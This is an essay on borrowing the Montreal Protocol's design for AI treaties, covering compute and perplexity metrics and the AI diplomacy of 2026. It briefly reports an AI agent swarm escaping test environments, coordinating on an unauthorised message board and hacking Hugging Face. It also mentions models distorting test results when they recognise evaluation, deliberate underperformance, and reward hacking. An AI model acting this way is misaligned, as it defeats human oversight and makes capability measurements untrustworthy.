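# Borrowing from the ozone treaties to design AI agreements

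## The ozone treaties and the proposals to copy them for AI

The world's governments used two treaties, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985) and the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987), to end the manufacture of most chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. This ozone filters out ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancers and cataracts. Since 2023, a few researchers have proposed the treaties as a precedent for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) or have borrowed particular rules from them for such agreements.

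### How the ozone treaties work

Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 to replace more hazardous substances in home refrigerators. By the middle of the century manufacturers were using them in air conditioners, plastics and hair spray, and in the early 1970s scientists began to suspect that they damaged the ozone layer. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recounts how a UN working group began drafting a treaty in January 1982, failed to agree on substance, and instead proposed a framework convention, which sets goals, research duties and procedures and leaves binding limits to later treaties. States adopted the convention in Vienna in March 1985. British scientists announced the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the same year, and in September 1987 states adopted the Montreal Protocol, which contains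 the binding limits.

Each party to the protocol (a state that has joined) reports every year how much of the listed chemicals it produced, imported and exported. These amounts are weighted by each chemical's ozone-depletion potential (ODP), so a kilogram of a very destructive chemical counts for more than a kilogram of a mild one. The limits on the weighted totals fall in steps, and the parties review them at least every four years. Before each review, expert panels report on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. Negotiators in 1987 could therefore start with limits that governments would accept, without having to get the final ones right, and the limits could be tightened as evidence and substitutes came in. The parties have also amended the protocol five times.

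A schedule like this achieves little if large countries ignore it, and most of the other rules deal with that problem. Developing countries that qualify under Article 5 of the protocol have later but still binding deadlines. A Multilateral Fund, financed by developed countries, covers the extra costs of compliance for Article 5 countries. Parties restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Only about 15 companies in the world made CFCs, so a country that refused to join risked losing its supply. The Stimson Center credits this threat and the fund with bringing in reluctant governments, including China's. Exemptions cover uses that have no feasible alternative yet. An Implementation Committee of ten parties deals with countries that miss their targets, usually by offering help first.

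The results are good by almost any standard. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* lists 198 ratifying parties, including every member of the United Nations. None has used the withdrawal clause (Finke, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). By July 2026, the parties had eliminated many of the listed chemicals, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). They were finishing the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had served as interim substitutes, and had started to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The 2022 scientific assessment, to which more than 200 scientists contributed, projects that the ozone layer will recover by the middle of the century. The HFC phase-down could also avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to an estimate reported by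 illuminem, a sustainability outlet. Contributions to the Multilateral Fund had reached $5 billion by November 2023, a small sum relative to these results.

The Montreal Protocol has not stopped all production of the chemicals it covers. In 2018 scientists reported a rise in emissions of CFC-11, which had been completely banned since 2010, and a British campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, traced them to illegal production in China. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon says production of such chemicals has now "pretty much ceased" except where factories use them as raw material for something else. Winn (2026), in *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*, reports that the protocol does not restrict this use and that it could delay the ozone layer's recovery by years.

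### Compute, training runs and open-weight models

An AI agreement would also need something to count, and most proposals would use computing power. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers through training, a long computation that adjusts them repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. One complete computation of this kind is a training run. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. "Compute" means the computing power used for training or inference, and also the specialised, expensive chips that supply it. The usual reference point is Nvidia's H100, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to add up stocks of different chips.

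The size of a training run is a count of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates this total from processing speed, which is FLOP per second, and notes that an agreement could set its threshold in terms of either. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places general-purpose models in a higher risk class if their training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. To get a sense of that figure, take an H100 at a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Ten thousand of them at full speed would need

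10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 10⁴) = 10⁶ seconds,

or about twelve days. Real training runs get well under half of the peak, so a month is more realistic.

Treaty designers focus on compute because it is physical. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Scher (2025) observes that one H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much electricity as a town and is hard to hide. Scher also cautiously estimates that about three factories worldwide make the central component of these chips.

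A model's weights (its parameters) are much harder to control than chips. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After that, nobody can recall the copies, and a limit on future training doesn't affect them.

### Who has proposed copying the ozone treaties

Some people cite the ozone treaties only to show that governments can agree to stop making something. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only a single international laboratory be allowed to train advanced AI. Everywhere else, a moratorium would apply to training runs above a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its conclusion cites the phase-out of CFCs as a precedent, alongside the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and the trade rules on access to medicines.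 It describes the phase-out as a shift to "the safer HFC technology", which is only half right because HFCs are greenhouse gases thousands of times as potent as carbon dioxide, and in 2016 the parties had to amend the protocol to phase them down as well. MAGIC borrows no working rule from the protocol and sets aside the question of political feasibility.

Scher's talk uses the precedent in much the same way. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting AI development before it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The talk presents a draft treaty that would ban large training runs, monitor medium-sized ones, gather chips into facilities open to inspection and restrict some research. Scher lists the Montreal Protocol last among the historical analogies, after the US–Soviet arms agreements, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty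 and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. From these, Scher argues only that such things "have been done before to some extent", so the idea should not be a non-starter.

Other proposals focus on a particular part of the protocol. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, highlights the finance and technology transfer that made the protocol attractive to developing countries, and suggests that similar arrangements could address the worry that safety measures put some countries or companies at a disadvantage. The trade rules interest people who want countries to lose something if they leave a treaty. The United States has given notice of withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement twice, with few consequences for itself. An AI treaty modeled on the ozone treaties would instead tie membership to something valuable, such as access to the other parties' markets.

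Finke borrows the most from the ozone treaties. He assumes an agreement among the NATO states and China that caps the compute in a training run, and considers how the parties would decide when to raise the cap. Nobody can yet specify what would make further development safe, so Finke adopts the two-stage design of the Vienna Convention, whose parties also knew too little to commit to specific measures and committed to research first. But Finke argues that an AI agreement cannot spend its first stage on research alone, because AI development is fast and exponential, whereas ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear. Finke would put the limits in force from the start and give a new organisation five years to propose conditions for relaxing them.

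That is a short list, and most proposals for AI treaties draw on other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the models that scholars use for international AI institutions: the civil aviation organisation, the climate science panel, the physics laboratory CERN, health partnerships, financial standard-setters and arms control agreements. The ozone treaties are not on the list. The draft treaty in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) builds on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and an earlier AI treaty proposal. The full draft agreement that Scher and three colleagues published later in 2025 also draws mostly on arms control. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes the core of that agreement as finding and monitoring a large share of the world's AI chips,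 letting them run existing models, and keeping them from large-scale training. Where designs of this kind resemble the ozone rules, they were mostly not copied from them.

Veterans of the ozone treaties have been writing about the climate. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, credit the protocol with delaying climate tipping points. Zaelke (2026), in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*, presents the treaty as proof that quick action on short-lived climate pollutants is possible. The Stimson Center's study is closer to AI because it looks for lessons about accountability in cyberspace.

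### Where AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

No international agreement limits how much compute anyone may use to train an AI model. The first legally binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention of 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Other international initiatives on AI are largely voluntary. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the main ones, including the OECD's principles of 2019, UNESCO's recommendation of 2021 and the G7's Hiroshima process of 2023, and reports a common complaint among researchers that such efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular "global dialogue" on AI governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

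Political attention to AI has grown much faster than the law. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). One reason for this attention is that in July a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of the technology. He also proposed a multilateral system for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, and chose the nuclear diplomacy of the Cold War as the precedent, according to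 정's *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (2026).

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from the most advanced AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the speakers' requests. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states assess frontier models. Much of what they requested concerns shared measurement and reporting, which the ozone treaties use as a basis for limits.

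The United States has consistently opposed international control of AI. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. A year later Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and President Trump told the General Assembly that the country rejects any attempt to control AI. China's government publicly takes the opposite position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council to make the UN the main channel for AI governance and to work towards a global framework with broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Fu also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, and attacked exclusive "small circles" in technology.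 However, supporting a framework does not mean accepting a cap, and Fu's speech as Xinhua reported it contains no proposal to limit training or compute.

The two governments have nonetheless begun to deal with each other directly on AI. In late September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in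 military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The news aggregator BigGo Finance, in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), also reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and adds that Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved. On the ozone timeline, this is probably somewhere before the Vienna Convention, because the two countries that matter most have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not yet to develop common measures.

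### The general objection and the reply

The main reason to doubt that the ozone treaties can be copied for AI is that ozone was an easier problem. Scher compares the CFC market at the time of the protocol, about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. The comparison is loose, since one figure measures a market and the other the value of a company's shares, and Scher guesses that the real gap is about thirtyfold. Even so, governments would be giving up far more with AI. The lack of a substitute may be the more serious difference. Chemical companies fought the controls until they saw them as inevitable, then looked for replacements and sold those instead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists identifiable alternative technologies among the conditions that made the protocol work, along with a clear scientific consensus and economic arrangements that dealt with who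 would bear the costs. As Scher says, more powerful AI is directly more dangerous, so there is no obvious harmless substitute.

The usual reply is that a mechanism can be borrowed without the conditions that helped it. A procedure such as a rule for revising limits, or a panel that reports every four years, doesn't depend on the price of refrigerants. Finke's proposal, for example, keeps Vienna's two stages but changes what is left to the second, because AI moves faster. The ozone treaty also helped create some of its own favourable conditions. Industry sped up its search for substitutes once controls looked certain, and the Multilateral Fund gave China a reason to join that it had not had in 1987. This reply shows that negotiators could write such rules for AI, but not that Washington or Beijing would sign them. It is also weaker for the rules that relied on cheap substitutes. The Multilateral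 Fund could pay a factory to switch from one chemical to another, but an AI fund would first have to work out what it was paying people to switch to.

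## Choosing what to count

The Montreal Protocol limits national totals, so before negotiators could argue about how far to cut, they had to agree how to add up chemicals that do different amounts of damage. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face a harder version of this problem, because developers get more out of the same amount of computation every year, while a kilogram of CFC-11 does as much damage today as it did in 1987.

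### How a country calculates its ozone figure

Each party uses the method in UNEP's *Article 3*, the UN Environment Programme's text of that part of the protocol. The party multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by the chemical's ODP, then adds up the results within a group of listed chemicals. Take a country that produces 100 tonnes of CFC-11, with an ODP of 1.0, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, with an ODP of 0.8:

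100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 ODP-tonnes.

Suppose the country has to halve this figure to 70. It could cut 70 tonnes of CFC-11 and leave CFC-113 alone (30 + 40 = 70), eliminate CFC-113 and cut only 30 tonnes of CFC-11, or halve both. Manufacturers used CFC-11 largely to blow foam and CFC-113 to clean electronics, so a country with a big electronics industry would probably prefer the first option. All three options protect the ozone layer equally, and negotiators don't have to work out which use is cheaper to abandon. A limit on plain tonnage would have given countries a reason to drop whichever chemical was easiest to replace, even if it did the least damage to ozone.

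This freedom applies only within a group. Halons, which firefighters used in extinguishers, have ODPs of 3 to 10 and are in a different group from the CFCs, so a country can't keep its halons by cutting CFCs more deeply.

"Production" is also a smaller number than what leaves the factory. Under Article 1 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, a party subtracts whatever it destroys with an approved technology and whatever other factories use up entirely as feedstock, meaning raw material for another chemical. Recycled chemicals don't count as production either. So if a factory makes 200 tonnes of CFC-11, sells 60 tonnes as feedstock and destroys 10, its country reports 130. The country then calculates

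consumption = production + imports − exports.

Consumption in this sense has little to do with use. A country that produces 140 ODP-tonnes, imports 30 and exports 50 has consumed 120, even if all of it is still in a warehouse. The formula has a useful property, though. When parties trade only with each other, every import is somebody else's export, so trade cancels out of the world total and world consumption equals world production. Each shipment also appears in two countries' books. (Since 1993 parties have not been allowed to subtract exports to non-parties, which is really a trade measure.)

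### Where in the chain to count

The negotiators counted CFC production instead of something closer to the harm, such as chlorine in the stratosphere or ozone lost. Nobody can trace a lost ozone molecule to a country, but the few manufacturers knew how much CFC they had made.

*From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector et al., 2026) considers the same choice for the injection of reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. It describes a chain from the particles injected, to the particle layer, to the sunlight it reflects, to the climate's response and its effects on people. Policymakers care most about the end of the chain, but estimates rely more on models at each step. The paper therefore recommends counting at the furthest point that states can still measure for themselves and attribute to the activity. Three of its four authors work for a company that develops such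 particles, so they have an interest in making measurement look feasible, but the reasoning is sound regardless of that interest.

The chain for AI runs roughly from chips to the operations in a training run, then to how well the resulting model predicts text, what it can do after further training, and finally harm. People have proposed counting something at every stage before harm. For each quantity, a drafter would want to know whether states can measure it, how closely it tracks danger, and how easily a developer could lower it without making anything safer.

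### Training FLOP and H100-equivalents

The most detailed definitions are in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The precedents for its numerical caps are the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, the Washington Naval Treaty's limits on warships and the START limits on warheads.

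The draft uses two units. The first is the total number of operations in a training run, including pre-training (the initial training on a large dataset) and post-training (everything afterwards, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Developers could lower their count by computing with shorter, less precise numbers, so the draft requires them to count either the actual operations or the equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

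The second unit is for hardware. Total Processing Performance, or TPP, comes from American export rules on chips:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations. An H100 does 494.5 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as large, so its TPP is practically the same. A chip's H100-equivalent is its TPP divided by 15,824.

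The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and requires developers to report runs above 10²² FLOP and get inspectors' approval before starting. For post-training, which includes any further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP. Chip owners may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. In 2025 that many H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job. The draft also caps their combined memory at 1,280 gigabytes, to make it harder to spread a secret training run across many small clusters.

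These numbers depend on each other, because the cap on unmonitored chips is meant to make an illegal training run too slow to be worth attempting. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation they perform 7.9 × 10¹⁵, which gives the following training times.

| Size of run | Rule in the draft | Time on an unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Report and get approval above this | About 15 days |
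| 10²³ FLOP | No post-training above this | About 5 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training above this | About 4 years |

At 8-bit precision the chips do twice as many operations per second and all these times halve.

The top and bottom rows look deliberate. Four years is a long time to run an illegal project, and a 15-day run is small enough that missing a few probably wouldn't matter. The middle row is more worrying, because someone could download an open-weight model, train it further on 16 chips in an office, and pass the post-training limit within half a year without owning enough hardware to attract an inspector. A developer could also split the work across 250 such clusters and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days, if the training software could tolerate slow connections. The draft would treat them as a single cluster because they work on the same job, but inspectors would first have to find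 out that they do.

FLOP is still relatively easy to measure. Developers plan large training runs in advance and know roughly how many operations each will take, so a limit can apply before the model exists. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose operations because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before it is trained.

### Why a FLOP is not like a kilogram of CFC-11

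Two papers from 2024 shaped the debate over compute thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defended them as a first filter because training compute correlates with capability, regulators can know it before a model is finished, outsiders can check it, and it is easy to calculate. They didn't think compute alone should determine what a developer must do about a risky model. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* responded to the wider enthusiasm for such thresholds, arguing that the relation between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Smaller models kept overtaking larger ones, and some of the improvement came from techniques that used hardly any training compute. Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time and an index that combines several measures.

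These positions are closer than they sound. A regulator who uses FLOP to pick out models for closer review can tolerate a fair number of errors. Hooker's argument is strongest against a treaty that bans everything above a FLOP threshold, because that threshold has to stay meaningful for years.

The usual estimate of the drift comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, also in 2024: the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by about a factor of three each year. Scher and colleagues rely on it, and it has large consequences for their own thresholds. After four years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take

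10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do that in 18 days instead of four years. Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues attribute a 7.2-fold reduction in training compute to a single invention, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, a restriction the ozone negotiators never had to consider for chemistry.

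The factor of three is now more than two years old and may be too low. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and finds that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both rates measure results rather than efficiency and mix better methods with larger budgets, so neither can replace the factor of three in the calculation above, but they make it hard to argue that the drift has slowed.

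The ozone parties have changed a weight too. In *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, they lowered the ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide, a fumigant, from 0.7 to 0.6 to reflect a new scientific estimate. Because methyl bromide is alone in its group and its limits are percentages of a baseline year, the revision mostly cancels out as long as parties recalculate the baseline as well. A weight for FLOP would have to rise every year to reflect a real change rather than a revised estimate, and it would apply to an absolute threshold, so the increase would not cancel out. The alternative is to keep the weight at 1 and lower the threshold each year to a third of its previous value, which requires a procedure for changing limits quickly.

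A treaty would also have to specify which FLOP to count. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning. A treaty that counted only pre-training would miss most of this. The draft treaty's definition does cover reinforcement learning, and its lower limit for post-training in effect gives each FLOP there ten times the weight of a pre-training FLOP. This weighting is crude, but it is probably the nearest thing to an ODP in any AI proposal. A final text would also have to state whether successive rounds of post-training on one model are added together. If they aren't, a developer could do ten rounds of 9 × 10²² FLOP without breaking the limit.

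Inference, the computation done when a model is used, is harder to deal with. A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it make a hundred attempts and keeping the best. Neither method changes the model's parameters or adds to the count of training computation. Scher and colleagues mention this as an early sign that their approach may weaken, and acknowledge that controls on inference would be more invasive.

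In distillation, developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model's count doesn't include the computation used to train the stronger one. Under the draft's definitions, it would also seem to qualify as a new model, with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP rather than the 10²³ that applies to further training of old models. Inspectors could notice distillation in runs above 10²² FLOP, because they get to see the training data for those, but they would see nothing of smaller runs.

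### Counting chips the way the protocol counts chemicals

A threshold for single training runs has no real counterpart in the ozone treaties. It is closer to a rule about the size of individual factories. The ozone formula itself would fit chips much better, because countries manufacture, import and export them, and TPP can serve as the weight. Take a country that makes no AI chips and imports 100,000 H100s and 50,000 H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. An H20 has a TPP of 2,368, or 0.15 of an H100:

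100,000 × 1.0 + 50,000 × 0.15 = 107,500 H100-equivalents.

As with ODP-tonnes, the country could choose between a few powerful chips and many weak ones. But the weight is right only for some purposes. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and moves data in and out of it faster. Inference depends heavily on memory, so a weight of 0.15 greatly understates the H20's value for running models. Scher and colleagues accept this kind of error because they think speed matters more than memory overall, which is reasonable if training is the main concern. They also see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they base their cluster rule on total capacity.

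On measurability, chips do at least as well as CFCs did, because so few factories can make them. The trouble is that a chip keeps working for years. An annual limit on imports would control how fast a country's capacity grows but not how much it has, and Scher and colleagues insist on locating the chips that already exist because what matters is the absolute number outside monitoring. An AI treaty would have to count the stock:

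this year's stock = last year's stock + production + imports − exports − chips destroyed.

The link between chips and harm is weaker. One H100 at 50% utilisation performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations a year, so the country in the example could perform 1.7 × 10²⁷. That is enough for 1,700 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, but the chips could instead be used all year to answer questions, with no training at all. A limit on chips alone would restrict hospitals and AI laboratories equally. To spare ordinary use, an agreement has to take into account what the chips are used for.

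Drafters should be wary of exempting inference the way the protocol exempts feedstock. The rationale for both exemptions is that the dangerous thing is supposedly used up along the way. But some feedstock leaks out, which may now delay the recovery of the ozone layer, and the outputs of inference can similarly become training data for the next model.

### Measuring capabilities directly

A limit on what models can do would address the harm most directly. It would also automatically cover gains from better algorithms, reinforcement learning and distillation, since a test result doesn't depend on how the developer achieved it.

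But tests come after training, when the model already exists and somebody may steal it or the developer may release its weights. This is a bit like measuring CFCs once they have reached the stratosphere. A treaty could require tests at intervals during training, which helps if abilities emerge gradually.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are growing fast and also becoming harder to measure. Results depend on how much help the model gets, such as tools and time to reason, so a developer who wanted a low score could provide less of it. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may distort the results even if the developer wants an accurate score. An ODP has none of these problems, because a chemical such as CFC-11 behaves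 the same way whether or not it is being tested.

### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure between training FLOP and tested capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it for shared safety standards.

Perplexity expresses how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The text is divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the average over *N* tokens is the log-perplexity, also called the loss:

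log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*.

Lower scores are better. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models have scored below 0.8. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and 0.76 to 47%. The difference seems small, which is part of why it is difficult to choose a limit.

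Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

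On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made this company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their proposal is also for companies and does not yet include states as parties.

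The best argument for perplexity is that it reflects efficiency gains in pre-training that a FLOP count misses. If a developer finds a method that is three times as efficient, the same compute produces a lower loss, which brings the model closer to the limit without anyone having to revise the rules. A METR employee, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), called perplexity a much better guide than compute alone for this reason, but doubted that it was exactly the right metric.

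Negotiators who based a limit on the pre-2026 trend in the scores of OpenAI's models would have been badly wrong within a year. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted trends to those scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Pachocki thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pre-training could arrive as soon as 2027.

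Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve, praised OpenAI for sharing its data and offered to work on common measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor sole basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, and thus much of what makes current models capable. Limiting loss would also push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems because models can learn to pursue the reward instead of doing what people wanted.

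Strong numbers support the first objection. Anthropic scored OpenAI's older models on its internal capability index, and Sina Finance's *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026) gives these figures from Kaplan's reply.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, scores rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet while loss stayed nearly constant. Don't Worry About the Vase similarly concludes from OpenAI's chart that pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning.

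In 2026 the two kinds of measure diverged in the opposite direction. Loss started falling seven times as fast, while two composite capability indexes stayed on trend. METR researchers hypothesise that models may differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Some of the change in loss could also be an artefact, since OpenAI says it tested on a small amount of text. Whatever the explanation, a treaty that set a limit using one of these measures would have had very different results from a treaty that used the other.

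Comparing companies is also a problem, but an easier one to solve. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. That gap is as large as the one between GPT-4 and the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that such an adjustment would be easy.

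The test text is a bigger obstacle for a treaty. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of its own private code, so no other company or government can check the numbers. A public test set would allow such checks, but developers could train on it, which would lower the loss without improving the model, or deliberately do badly on it. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to worsen perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities a developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thinks most other plausible metrics are easier to game.

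During a pause at a perplexity limit, companies could also keep improving their training methods, then jump ahead when the limit moves. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, lists this among the concerns Anthropic raised. Stein-Perlman makes the same point and prefers caps on compute. A compute cap doesn't stop research into methods either, but it does limit the experiments researchers can run. CFC producers could not have used a pause this way, since a factory that stood idle for two years did not restart with a stronger chemical.

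### Using more than one measure

The parties to the ozone treaties use different measures for different chemicals. HFCs have almost no ozone depletion potential, so when the parties decided to limit them, they added a second weight, global warming potential, and expressed the totals as equivalent amounts of carbon dioxide. One HFC is mostly an unwanted by-product of making other refrigerants. The parties count its emissions at each factory, including leaks and vents, because a limit on intended production would have missed most of it.

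AI negotiators could similarly use different measures for different purposes. H100-equivalents suit national totals, and total training FLOP, including post-training, suits limits on individual runs. States have a realistic chance of checking both without a company's private test data. Loss and capability test scores would be more useful as reporting requirements than as limits. If loss falls much faster than the growth in compute can explain, or test scores jump while FLOP stays flat, the parties would know that their FLOP threshold is outdated and roughly how far to lower it. This approach resembles Hooker's combined index but keeps the measures separate, so a company can't offset a bad result on one with a good result on another.

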